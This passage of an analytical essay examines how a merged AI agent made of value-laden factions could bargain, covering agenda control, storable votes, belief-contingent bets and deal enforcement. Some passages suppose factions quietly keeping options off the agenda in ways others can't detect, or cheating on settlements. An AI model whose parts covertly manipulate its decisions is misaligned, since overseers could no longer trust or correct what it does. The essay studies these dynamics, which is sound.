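An offer can only upset a deal if it reaches a vote, so rules about what may reach a vote can produce stability even when preferences form a cycle. The political scientist Shepsle calls this a structure-induced equilibrium. He focuses on rules that divide work among committees by subject and limit how the full assembly can amend proposals.

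In this cycle, a faction that can keep its worst option off the agenda gets its best one. Suppose the merged agent lets only the river faction propose new dams, and it proposes none. The agent then has to choose between the line and building nothing, and the line wins with the votes of the electricity and river factions. The forest and electricity factions would both prefer the dam, but they can't bring it to a vote. If the forest faction could instead keep the line off the agenda, the agent would build nothing.

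Committees may also make trades easier to enforce. Weingast and Marshall, in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, argue that members of Congress trade influence over areas of policy, through seats on committees, instead of trading votes. Similarly, the river faction could give up its say over forests in return for control over rivers, so it would no longer need to rely on a promised vote.

But control over proposals is only useful if the other factions can't get around it. Shepsle and Weingast, in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, argue that the rights to block and initiate proposals don't by themselves explain committees' power, because other members can force a bill out of a committee or amend what it proposes. If the forest and electricity factions could add the dam as an amendment to the proposal for the line, the river faction's monopoly would be useless.

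The order of votes also matters. Under a common procedure that Miller describes, two options compete and the winner then faces a third. Suppose the agent first compares building nothing with the dam. If all factions vote honestly, building nothing wins and then loses to the line. But if the forest faction looks ahead, it votes for the dam, because its favourite, building nothing, would lose to the line, which it likes least. The dam then wins the first round and beats the line in the second. The river faction would want this order if the others voted honestly, but not if they looked ahead.

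A random order would give each option a one-in-three chance of winning, whether the factions vote honestly or look ahead. Each faction would again expect 0.6, as in the lottery between favourites. But factions could still bid for partners, because two that agreed on an option could vote for it in every round and win in any order.

Whoever sets the agenda could also exploit the factions by combining issues. Casella and Macé give an example based on work by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia. Each of three voters has a project worth 3 to her and −2 to each of the others. In separate votes, every project would fail two to one. An agenda setter who wants all three to pass can split each project in half and write three bills, each combining halves of two different projects. Each bill gives the two projects' owners 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 each, so they vote for it, while the third voter loses 2. All three bills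 pass, and every voter ends up with 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1.

*Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* explains Riker's 1980 objection that institutions are also chosen collectively, so the rules themselves are open to dispute. The forest and electricity factions together hold two-thirds of the votes, and both would gain by abolishing the river faction's control over dams. If a majority can change the agenda rules, the cycle returns as a dispute over those rules. Requiring unanimity for such changes would prevent this, but would also lock in any advantage the original rules gave one faction.

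The literature on moral parliaments contains little about who should control the agenda. In a comment reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom acknowledged that he and Ord had not defined a rule for setting it. Newberry and Ord would leave the choice of motions to common sense. That may be enough for a person considering her own options, but some part of a merged agent has to produce the list of possible plans. If that part came from the forest AI, it might rarely suggest a power line, and the other factions might find this hard to detect.

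The original AIs could agree on agenda rules before they merge, perhaps by having a part of the agent that belongs to no faction set the agenda. They could also let every faction propose options, so that no faction could keep a plan it dislikes off the agenda. But under majority rule, a faction left out of a deal could then break it by offering better terms to one of the factions involved.

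## Should the factions bargain once or at every decision?

Factions can trade concessions across decisions only if they bargain over those decisions together. A merged agent may face thousands of decisions, so its designers have to choose how many go into each round of bargaining. That choice can change what the agent does even when its value systems, weights and options stay the same.

### Jenny's two choices

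Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two others die, and she can give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. On the utilitarian view, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but where the money goes matters much more. On the common-sense view, homeless people have a slightly better claim to the money, but killing is much worse than letting people die. For each combination of choices, the table lists the utilitarian value first.

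| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Fund local homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Suppose Jenny applies the Nash bargaining solution to each choice separately. With only two options each time, the solution is to toss a fair coin. Each of the four combinations then has a one-in-four chance, so the expected value under both theories is (10 + 9 − 9 − 10)/4 = 0. One time in four, Jenny kills someone and funds the homeless, which is worth −9 under both theories.

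If Jenny settles the two choices together, each theory can concede the one it cares about less. She then lets two people die and funds extinction-risk work, a combination worth 9 to each theory.

This agreement doesn't depend on the credences being equal. Each theory's fallback is −10, the worst it could get from a Pareto optimal combination, so each gains 19 from the agreement. For each percentage point of added chance that the one person is killed, the common-sense side would lose 19 times as much as the utilitarian side gained, so the Nash solution includes such a chance only if utilitarianism has more than 95% credence. If utilitarianism has 90% credence, separate lotteries weighted by credence would give it 8 and common-sense morality −8, so even the dominant theory does better with the agreement.

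Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a weakness of the Nash approach. They call a model of one or a few choices a small world, and a model that includes more of a person's choices a grander one. The grandest model, which covers everything, is the most fundamental, but nobody could use it. A practical theory therefore has to give roughly the right answers in small worlds. Since there is no privileged way to divide life into small worlds, its answers should also be consistent across many different divisions. The Nash solution fails this test because it has Jenny toss two coins under one division and none under another.

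Maximising expected choiceworthiness passes the test if the choices are separable under every theory. With the numbers in the table and equal credences, letting two people die and funding extinction-risk work each win by 19 to 1, whether Jenny considers the choices together or apart. But this result depends on using one scale for both choices. If she rescaled each theory's values to run from 0 to 1 within each choice, the differences of 1 and 19 would both become 1, and she would be indifferent both times. Rescaling at every decision discards the information about which decisions have the most at stake under each theory.

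A joint settlement has its own weakness if the choices come at different times, because a faction that has already received its concession has a reason to ask for a fresh decision on the rest. Suppose a merged agent gives equal weight to a utilitarian and a common-sense faction, and has already let the two people die, as the settlement promised the common-sense faction. If a coin toss now decided the money question, the common-sense faction would expect 9.5 instead of 9, while the utilitarian faction would expect −0.5 instead of 9.

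### One session or many?

Newberry and Ord describe the same problem for moral parliaments. A parliament could meet to discuss one dinner, dinners in general, or every choice a person will ever face. Covering more decisions in one session leaves more room for compromise and makes inconsistent decisions less likely, but makes it harder to work out what the delegates would agree on.

Narrow sessions can produce a dominated sequence of decisions, meaning one that every theory ranks below another available sequence. Because seats depend only on credence, a session about a single decision can't give more weight to a theory that has much more at stake, or let a theory's delegates concede now in return for getting their way later. Newberry and Ord point out that this insensitivity to stakes also protects the parliament from fanaticism.

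Dominated sequences can arise without lotteries. Suppose a merged agent has three equal factions, and each faction has a project worth 5 to that faction and −1 to each of the others. If the agent holds a separate majority vote on each project, all three fail by two votes to one and every faction gets 0. If it carried out all three, every faction would get 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.

The problem shrinks as the parliament considers more decisions together, and disappears if it settles everything in one session. Newberry and Ord think such a session would be theoretically sound but too complex to offer much, if any, practical guidance. They suggest convening the parliament when it seems intuitively appropriate, such as when the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly clear. They don't settle when a parliament should repeal its earlier policies, leaving that for later work. A merged agent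 would need an answer, because a faction still waiting for its side of the bargain can't rely on a settlement that any later session can repeal.

A comment under a 2014 post by Dai raised the same dilemma and added a problem with holding a single session, which is that a person's credences may change. Suppose Alice's parliament meets once to plan the rest of her life, when the lenient theory has 60 seats and the demanding theory has 40. Next year, a convincing argument raises her credence in the demanding theory to 80%. If the plan is fixed, a theory she has largely given up still controls much of what she does. If she calls a new session, the first one wasn't final, and delegates who made concessions in return for later benefits may lose those benefits along with their seats.

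The commenter suggested that the delegates could bargain over policies with a branch for every way the credences might change, each weighted by its probability. The commenter called this solution even messier than the original, but still tentatively preferred one large decision to a series of small ones.

A merged agent can leave out most of these branches, because its weights don't depend on arguments in ethics. The factions would still have to allow for new facts that change what each wants the agent to do.

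### How far would more computing power help?

An AI could consider many more decisions at once than a person can, but listing every combination soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The agent doesn't need to list the combinations if there are two factions and the decisions are separable. For each decision they disagree on, it can divide the forest faction's stake by the electricity faction's and rank the decisions by this ratio. It can reach any Pareto optimal division by letting the forest faction decide everything above some point in the ranking and the electricity faction everything below it, with a lottery for at most one decision at the boundary. The Nash solution determines that point. An ordinary computer could rank a million decisions in about a second.

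Bargaining once is harder if the decisions interact. If the electricity faction wants the power line only when there is no new dam, the agent has to consider the line and the dam together. As more decisions depend on one another, it may have to compare a large share of the possible combinations. Each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number of combinations, so a computer twice as fast could check every combination for only one more decision in the same time.

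The agent doesn't know which decisions it will face. If each year could bring any of ten situations, there are 10^20 possible histories over 20 years, and a complete one-time settlement would have to cover them all. Some options depend on technologies that nobody has invented yet. A more capable agent can do more things, so it would probably have more decisions to settle as its ability to settle them grew.

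Even an imperfect package is an improvement if all the factions prefer it to deciding each issue separately, and more computing power would help them find larger and better packages. A merged agent might be able to settle a year's spending on thousands of projects in one session, which no human parliament could do properly, but it couldn't plan its whole future that way.

### Saving votes for important decisions

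In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposed a voting rule that links decisions over time without requiring anyone to settle them all at once. She wanted a way for the European Union to decide by majority while respecting each country's priorities. Her main example is the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, which meets regularly to decide whether to change interest rates.

Each member receives one vote per meeting and can cast it or save it. A member who saves the first vote can cast up to two at the second meeting, and one who saves both the first and second votes can cast up to three at the third. The side with more votes wins. If the votes are equal, the rule also counts the preferences of members who cast none, and a coin toss settles any remaining tie.

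Suppose each theory in Jenny's example is a faction that gets one new vote per decision and can save votes for later, and that the choice about killing comes first. The common-sense faction votes and the utilitarian faction saves its vote, so the agent lets two people die. The utilitarian faction then has two votes to one in the decision about the money, so the agent funds extinction-risk work. Both factions get 9. If the money came first, the factions would swap roles and reach the same result. If votes couldn't be saved, both decisions would be tied and go to a coin toss.

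This works without either faction promising anything. The table shows each faction's expected value for each way of handling the first vote, with the utilitarian faction's value first. It assumes that both factions cast all their remaining votes in the second.

| | Common-sense faction casts its vote | Common-sense faction saves its vote |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian faction saves its vote | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |
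| Utilitarian faction casts its vote | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |

The utilitarian faction does better by saving its vote, and the common-sense faction does better by casting its vote, whatever the other does. The deal over the power line was different, because each faction did better by breaking it. Here the common-sense faction also can't reopen the second decision after winning the first, because it has already spent the vote it would need.

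Casella points out that, unlike in vote trading, members act alone, so they don't need to find partners, outbid rivals or enforce promises. A trade between two members can also reduce a third's influence, whereas a member who spends several votes at once automatically gives everyone else more influence over the other decisions.

### What voters need to know

Jenny's factions knew that both decisions were coming, but voters in Casella's model don't know their own future preferences. A voter's preference on each proposal is a random number between −1 and 1, where the sign shows which side she is on and the size shows how much she cares.

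Suppose there are two voters and two meetings, and every number is equally likely. Each voter should cast her first vote if the size of her number, which measures how much she cares, is at least the average of 0.5, and save it otherwise. Under ordinary voting, each voter gets her way three-quarters of the time. With storable votes, she gets her way in the first meeting seven times in eight when she cares more than average and five times in eight when she cares less. According to Casella's formulas, storable votes raise her expected total over both meetings from 0.25 to about 0.28. Always siding with the voter who cares more would give 0.33.

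Casella proves that two voters gain from storable votes whenever they meet more than once, under a wide range of assumptions about how strongly they tend to feel. They gain even without working out the best strategy, as long as both follow the same rough rule and cast more votes when they care more.

This reduces the planning a merged agent's factions would need to do. To decide how many votes to spend on a power line, the forest faction only has to estimate how important the line is compared with the decisions it usually faces, and how its rivals are likely to vote. It doesn't have to list everything the agent might do in the next 20 years or compare its stakes with those of the electricity faction.

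Storable votes do less well with more voters. In groups of three or five, with two meetings and evenly spread preferences, they do slightly worse than ordinary votes. One reason is that people use up their remaining votes at the last meeting whether or not they care about the proposal. If only one of three voters saves her first vote, she has two at the last meeting, enough to tie with the other two voters, and may win the coin toss on a proposal that matters more to both of them. Storable votes also do less well when preferences are polarised, meaning that voters nearly always feel strongly. Casella's simulations suggest that storable votes do better over longer series of meetings.

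### Factions with unequal weights

Casella's voters all receive the same number of votes, but a merged agent's factions might not. Suppose Jenny's utilitarian faction gets 70 votes per decision and the common-sense faction gets 30. The utilitarian faction can cast 31 votes for killing, one more than its rival has. It then has 109 votes for the decision about the money, while its rival has at most 60. It wins both decisions and gets 10, leaving the common-sense faction with −10. Separate lotteries would have given them 4 and −4, and a joint Nash settlement would have given them 9 each.

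With two decisions, any faction with more than 60% of the votes can win both in this way. Winning every decision gets harder as the number of decisions grows, because the smaller faction can save up for any one of them and the larger faction has to be ready every time. A faction would need about 85% of the votes to be sure of winning all ten of ten decisions. Storable votes therefore protect a minority better when the agent uses them for many decisions.

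Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, studied storable votes as a way to increase the power of minorities without sacrificing overall efficiency. A minority that saves its votes can win occasionally, but only when it feels strongly and the majority does not. In their experiments, minorities won about as often as the theory predicted.

A faction might also save for one decision that matters far more than the rest, such as the design of the agent's successor. If every faction did this, the rule would offer little protection, because they would all arrive with full stocks and the largest faction would win.

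### Storable votes in the laboratory

Working out exactly how many votes to cast is difficult because the right number depends on how many votes everyone else has left and how they will use them. In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested whether people could do this well enough for the rule to work. In their main sessions, 182 students at Caltech and UCLA voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three proposals in a row.

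Students voted on two or three proposals in turn. They had one regular vote on each proposal, plus a stock of as many bonus votes as there were proposals. A computer assigned each student a random value for each proposal, between −100 and 100. Students saw each value only when the proposal came up, and earned money when the decision went their way. After each vote, they saw how many votes the others in their group had cast. Students were then randomly regrouped and repeated the exercise, 30 times in most sessions.

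The table shows what the theory predicted. A score of 0 means the group did no better than it would have by choosing at random whenever its members disagreed. A score of 100 means it always chose the side with the higher total value.

| Group size | Ordinary votes | Storable votes, two proposals | Storable votes, three proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 37 | 52.6 |
| Three | 85.7 | 80.4 to 85.7 | 80.7 |
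| Six | 80.8 | 86.5 | 86.1 |

For three voters and two proposals, the theory allows several equilibria with different scores, none of them better than ordinary voting.

Casella and colleagues found that the groups were almost exactly as efficient as predicted in every version of the experiment, although individual students didn't follow the predicted strategies closely. Nearly all of them cast more votes when they cared more, with a few mistakes, but the values at which they switched from one vote to two or three varied between students and usually differed from the theory's predictions. The gains seem to depend mainly on voters casting more votes when more is at stake, a rule that would be easy to build into a faction.

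The results are less encouraging for a merged agent with three factions, because the theory predicted no gain for groups of three. Casella and colleagues prove that voters with evenly spread preferences can always agree on thresholds that make everyone better off on average than ordinary voting does. For three voters, this would raise the score to about 89. But a faction might do better by departing from the agreed thresholds, so the factions would again need a way to enforce their agreement.

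More elaborate rules can do better than storable votes. Casella et al., in *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections*, cite a much more complicated method by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein that approaches the best possible total as the number of linked decisions grows.

The students also faced an easier problem than real factions would. Their values were independent from one proposal to the next, whereas a forest faction will oppose most projects that involve cutting down trees, so its rivals could predict many of its votes and plan around them. In Casella's original model, independence also removes any reason to hide one's preferences, because other voters can't infer a voter's later preferences from its current vote.

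The students couldn't change the voting rule after spending their votes, either. Casella notes that voters may want to renegotiate as the last meeting approaches, and assumes they can commit themselves in advance. Suppose the electricity faction has spent nearly all its votes by the tenth year, while the forest faction has saved hundreds. The electricity faction would gain from cancelling the old votes and giving everyone a new supply. If an ordinary majority of the delegates could approve this, saved votes would be worth no more than promises, and the forest faction would have little reason to save them.

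## Do old deals survive new information?

A merged agent can't settle its whole future in one session, partly because it doesn't yet know the facts that will matter. A settlement can allow for this by including conditions. Suppose the forest and electricity factions don't know whether rare owls nest along the direct route of the power line. They can agree that the line will take the long route if a survey finds owls and the direct route if it doesn't. They then won't need to renegotiate after the survey.

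The owls matter because they change how much the forest faction values that stretch of forest. But factions can also gain by making a deal depend on a fact that neither cares about, as long as they disagree about how likely it is to be true.

### Betting on a dry summer

Suppose the two factions have equal weights and the long route is worth 0.7 to each, so they agree on it. The forest faction is 90% sure that next summer will be dry, while the electricity faction is only 30% sure. The weather doesn't change what the power line is worth to either faction. Both could still expect to do better by waiting until autumn. If the summer is dry, the agent tosses a fair coin between cancelling the line and taking the long route. Otherwise, it builds the direct route.

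By their own estimates, the forest faction can expect 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 from this deal, and the electricity faction can expect 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.805. Both prefer the deal to a certain 0.7. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare such deals to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, a date that affects nobody's plans until they bet on it.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example in which two people own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. One is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the other is 90% sure that it will look green. An even split is worth 20 to each, but if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

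A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities couldn't carry out this bet. If the first person's weight were above two-thirds, she would get the whole cake whatever its colour, and if it were below one-third, she would get none. Between those weights, the robot would split the cake. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two options would tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one of the two people would still expect no more than 20.

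### Why the weights have to move

Critch proved that when the parties' beliefs differ, a Pareto optimal policy shifts weight towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the agent observed. A policy here is a complete plan for what the agent will do after anything it might observe.

Each faction judges a policy by its expected utility, E₁ or E₂, calculated with its own probabilities. The agent can choose between policies at random before it starts, so any weighted average of two attainable pairs (E₁, E₂) is also attainable. The attainable pairs therefore form a convex set, and every Pareto optimal pair maximizes w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ for some weights w₁ and w₂.

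The next step is to divide this total according to what the agent might observe. Each possible observation contributes

w₁ × P₁ × V₁ + w₂ × P₂ × V₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the factions gave the observation in advance, and V₁ and V₂ are the utilities they expect from what the agent does after it. What the agent does after a dry summer affects only the dry-summer part of the total. The best policy therefore maximises that part by itself, which means acting as if the weights were w₁P₁ and w₂P₂. Dividing each by their sum makes them add up to 1 again. The table does this for factions that start with equal weights.

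| Next summer | Forest faction | Electricity faction | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Not dry | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.125, 0.875 |

After a dry summer, cancelling the line scores 0.75 and the long route scores 0.7, so the agent cancels. Otherwise the direct route wins by 0.875 to 0.7. (The coin toss in the first version of the deal corresponds to a starting weight of about 0.44 for the forest faction, at which cancellation and the long route tie after a dry summer.)

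If the factions agree on every probability, P₁ always equals P₂ and the weights never change. The fixed weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem is therefore the special case in which all factions have the same beliefs.

The calculation is the same as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Critch uses this in the proof by imagining a hidden coin that determines both whose picture of the world is accurate and whose goals are correct. Critch notes that a person who acted on such a policy might feel that observing the world had answered a moral question. In Alice's parliament this would be a mistake, because a dry summer is no evidence that forests deserve protection. The merged agent's new weights reflect only whose predictions were more accurate.

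The theorem does not determine the starting weights. A policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, so the parties still have to bargain over those weights. The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Without that assumption, the electricity faction might treat its partner's confidence about the weather as evidence and revise its own estimate.

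In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Critch argued that people rarely know exactly what they disagree about, because they may be using words or concepts differently. Two merging AIs could check more thoroughly whether they mean the same things. If they pooled all their information, as Dai proposed, they might also have fewer disagreements left to bet on. Critch suggests that a party with valuable information might trade it for a larger weight.

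### Losing a little at every step

The agent keeps settling bets as long as it keeps making observations. Suppose the electricity faction gives each event in a long series a 60% chance, the forest faction gives each a 50% chance, and 60% of them happen. The forest faction is only slightly wrong each time. But if it starts with half the weight and never revises its estimate, it will have about 12% after 100 observations and 0.2% after 300. If it learned from the results, it would lose less, but it would regain the lost weight only by predicting better than the electricity faction later.

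Critch told Filan that the result was not a recommendation. Such a policy attracts people to cooperate partly by letting them bet on their own mistaken beliefs, so there is a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. Critch worried that if somebody simply applied the formula, everyone would sign up enthusiastically and those with inaccurate beliefs would end up badly off.

One referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted a later version of the work, doubted that people would sign such a deal, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an unfair one that is Pareto optimal. Another thought the rule would give parties less reason to misreport their beliefs, because false predictions would reduce their weight. But Critch's paper lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem, because a party could still exaggerate how well it would do without a deal or how much the agent's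 decisions affect it.

### An agent on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that works this way. It moves north, south, east or west across a grid called FrozenLake. Every move succeeds in one version of the grid, but the other version is slippery, and each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not intend.

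The agent serves two principals, the paper's word for the parties who own it. The first wants it to reach goal 1 and is certain every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the lake is slippery. The agent knows both sets of beliefs from the start and calculates a policy from them, so despite the paper's title it doesn't learn from rewards.

When Desai and colleagues put the agent on the version of the lake where moves always succeed, it first headed for goal 2 in the top right corner. The first principal believed that moves succeed with probability 1, and the second believed 0.8, so each successful move multiplied the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by 1.25. Eight successes in a row multiply it by about 6. At the ninth frame of the recorded run, the agent turned downwards and went to goal 1.

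When the same policy ran on the slippery lake, the first move failed. The first principal had given this failure a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. A faction that is certain of any prediction therefore risks losing all its influence in one step.

Desai and colleagues also asked how the losing principal would judge the deal as the agent acted, since a party that expects little from the agent may be tempted to stop cooperating. From each position the agent reached, they ran 100 simulations based on the losing principal's beliefs. On the lake where every move succeeded, the second principal still expected a good chance of success until the ninth frame, after which its estimate fell sharply. On the slippery lake, the first principal could see immediately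 that the agent would never reach goal 1.

The experiment confirms that the agent follows the formula and shows when a loser would notice. But the principals were only sets of numbers and couldn't leave or interfere, so the experiment can't show whether a real loser would accept the result. The grid was also tiny, and the agent could always see exactly where it was.

### Tom and Eve

Factions that agree on every probability can still make deals that depend on what they later discover, if a discovery would change how much they could achieve. In an example Dai gave in 2014, Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about herself in the near future. Both think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support only about 10^120 computing operations before it runs down, and a 50% chance that it can support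 at least 3^^^3. The second number is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each an exponent of the one below it.

They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be the small one, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be the large one. Eve's expected gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100,000 = $450,000. Tom gains if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe, and he thinks the ratio is incomparably higher because so many more lives are at stake there.

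Dai then applied this to a moral parliament, where delegates who care about the far future would trade their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Suppose a person has 40% credence in a theory like Tom's and 60% in theories focused on the near term. The 40 far-future delegates might trade all their seats in the small universe for 20 extra seats in the large one. Our best current estimate is that we live in the small one. If the parliament had met before physicists reached that estimate, near-term delegates would now hold all 100 seats, even though the person still had 40% credence in the far-future theory.

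Dai still cared about the far future, so Dai asked whether to act as though the delegates had made the deal. Because physicists might revise their view of the universe again, Dai also asked whether the delegates should make such deals now.

This result is awkward for the proposal that a parliament should settle everything in one session, because such a session would recommend this kind of trade, since every theory gains from it in expectation. Dai thinks that maximising expected choiceworthiness faces a version of the same problem. It could arise from the choice of scale, for example. Suppose the far-future theory's values run from 0 to 1 in the small universe and from 0 to 1,000,000 in the large one. If we rescale each theory once, so that its values over all possible situations run from 0 to 1, this theory's values in the small universe will run only from 0 to one millionth. Fixing the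 scale once was supposed to keep an agent consistent, but here it removes nearly all of one theory's influence over the universe we seem to live in.

### Should anyone honour a deal that nobody made?

One reply to Dai was that a parliament should make conditional deals, in which the discovery determines where resources go. But Tom and Eve's deal is already conditional. As another commenter pointed out, both sides would support terms that left the far-future delegates with little power if the future turned out to be short.

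Someone else questioned whether the near-term part of a person could have kept its promise. If the universe had proved to be large, that part would have owed the far-future part years of extra work and sacrifice, which a person might be unable to deliver. If one part can't keep its promise, the other has no reason to keep its own. This may excuse a person from the deal, but a merged agent could transfer money or votes whatever it discovered.

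The same commenter argued that we can explain the sensible part of the conclusion without any deal. A philanthropist who learns that the universe is large should give more to far-future causes because they now offer better opportunities, and one who learns that it is small should give less. This is probably right about the direction of the change, but it doesn't explain why a theory with 40% credence should lose all influence.

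Perhaps the example just shows that a parliament is a bad model of how to decide. Dai admitted becoming more sceptical of the model, but pointed out that banning trades would bring back the problem of dominated choices. In the 2018 post *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai restated the argument for acting as if the deal had been made, and granted that a total utilitarian might not accept it.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked in a 2019 forum thread, *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* Another user pointed to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's draft. Dai replied that the draft didn't address the problem of Tom and Eve, which seemed to be a "central open problem" for moral parliaments and for moral uncertainty in general. Two doctoral theses on moral uncertainty didn't seem to cover it either, and Ord had told Dai that the forthcoming book *Moral Uncertainty* contained nothing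 particularly relevant.

One person in the thread suggested giving every delegate the same attitude to the future, or having a separate delegate for each combination of altruism or egoism with patience or impatience, but suspected that similar problems would recur in another form. They would, because the trade only requires that a discovery raise the stakes more for one theory than for another. An egoist as patient as Tom would still care far less about how many lives the universe could hold.

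Open Philanthropy's fairness agreement was a practical attempt to honour an imaginary deal of this kind. Two AIs that sign a real contract before they merge know its terms, but one of them will later learn that the contract favoured the other.

### What would hold the loser to the deal?

Once Tom knows he lives in the small universe, he gains nothing by paying Eve. The electricity faction is in a similar position after a dry summer. It would get 0.35 on average from the coin toss it agreed to, and would rather go back to the long route, which guarantees it 0.7. Critch and Russell say that contracts with built-in bets could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

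If the merged agent is a single calculation that updates its weights by the formula, no one has to agree to keep the deal, because the original AIs no longer exist and the agent follows its policy. However, Critch and Russell point out that the people who commission an AI usually continue to exist and may keep some control over it, a case they leave to later work. Factions that survive the merger as separate parts raise the same difficulty.

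Repeated dealing is one thing that might keep such factions honest. In the 60–40 vote on a long route worth 0.8 to both sides, each faction could gain by voting for its favourite instead. Suppose they now face a similar decision every year and can see the votes afterwards. If either cheats, both vote for their favourites forever. Cheating gains the forest faction 0.92 − 0.8 = 0.12 this year and costs it 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 in every later year. If it counts each year's results at a fraction r of the year before, the later losses add up to

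0.2 × (r + r² + r³ + …) = 0.2r / (1 − r)

This equals 0.12 when r is 0.375, so the forest faction keeps the deal if next year counts for at least 0.375 times as much as this year. The electricity faction gains only 0.08 by cheating and then loses 0.4 a year, so it keeps the deal if r is at least one-sixth. The forest faction is harder to keep in the deal because it is larger and does better when cooperation ends.

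The fraction also includes any doubt about whether there will be a next round. If both factions know which decision is the last, nothing deters cheating on that one. Cheating on the second-to-last decision then has no further penalty either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier decision, so the deal fails from the start. An unusually important decision can also break the deal. Even if r is 0.9, the forest faction's future losses are worth only 1.8, so it would cheat on a decision with more than 15 times the usual stakes, and the design of the agent's successor could easily be that important.

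A threat of permanent punishment is also hard to believe, because carrying it out hurts both factions. After a breach, both would do better if they agreed to start again, and a faction that expects to be forgiven has less reason to keep the deal. If the punishment lasted only one round, r would have to be at least 0.6 for the deal to hold.

Shifting weights make such deals more fragile. Suppose a faction's chance of winning the lottery equals its current weight, p. If the long route is again worth 0.8 to each faction, a faction keeps the deal only if r is at least p / (4(1 − p)). With equal weights, that minimum is 0.25. When a dry summer raises the forest faction's weight to 0.75, its minimum r also rises to 0.75. A second dry summer would raise its weight to 0.9 if the factions had made the same predictions about it. The forest faction would then expect more from the lottery than from the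 long route, so it would have no reason to cooperate, however much it cared about the future.

Tom, the loser, owes everything he has under the deal, so Eve has nothing left to threaten him with if he refuses to pay. Two AIs that expect to need each other's cooperation might therefore agree to limit their bets, so that the loser always keeps some weight that it could lose by breaking the agreement. In exchange, they would give up some expected gains.

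### Bargaining with one's future self

People have to keep agreements with themselves without a court or a partner to enforce them. In books such as *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower as a bargain between a person's present and future selves. His starting point is that people and other animals discount delays steeply at first and then more gently, so they prefer the larger, later of two rewards when both are far off but switch to the smaller, sooner one when it is close.

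Suppose the value of a reward is its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A drink one night has size 60, and feeling well the next day has size 100. Ten days before that night, the drink is worth 60/11, or about 5.5, and feeling well is worth 100/12, or about 8.3, so the person plans to stay sober. On the night itself, the drink is worth 60 and feeling well is worth only 50, so the person now prefers to drink.

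A personal rule, such as never drinking on weekdays, makes each choice a test of whether the person will keep the rule in future. If she believes that drinking tonight means drinking on the next three nights, she has to compare two series of rewards. Four nights of drinking are worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125, and four mornings of feeling well are worth 50 + 33 + 25 + 20 = 128, so abstaining is the better choice, although her preferences about any single night have not changed.

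Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Later selves can't directly punish tonight's self for giving in, but they lose confidence in the rule and have less reason to keep it. The usual way to cheat is to find an exception. A person who drinks only because it is her birthday may hope that the lapse won't count as a precedent. Rules with clear boundaries are easier to keep because they leave less room for such exceptions.

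New information gives a merged agent's factions similar excuses. A faction that wants to escape a settlement can argue that nobody foresaw this discovery and that ignoring the terms once will do no harm. This argument is harder to make if the settlement lists its conditions precisely. But the comparison doesn't fit a case like Tom's, because he will learn the size of the universe only once. Paying Eve is not obviously one of a series of similar choices, so he might reasonably think that refusing would set no precedent.

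### Policies chosen before the facts are in

Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009, gives Tom a reason to pay that doesn't depend on future rounds. Under most decision theories, an agent learns what it can and then chooses the best action given what it knows. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have judged best before learning anything. Tom's best policy at the outset was to pay in the small universe and collect in the large one, so an updateless Tom pays even though he now knows he will never collect.

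If Tom reconsidered the deal after each discovery, he would refuse to pay. If Eve could predict this, she wouldn't sign, and he would lose his chance of the $100,000. Updatelessness is therefore valuable to an agent whose partners can tell how it will behave. Two AIs that can inspect each other's code before merging are better placed to make such deals than two people.

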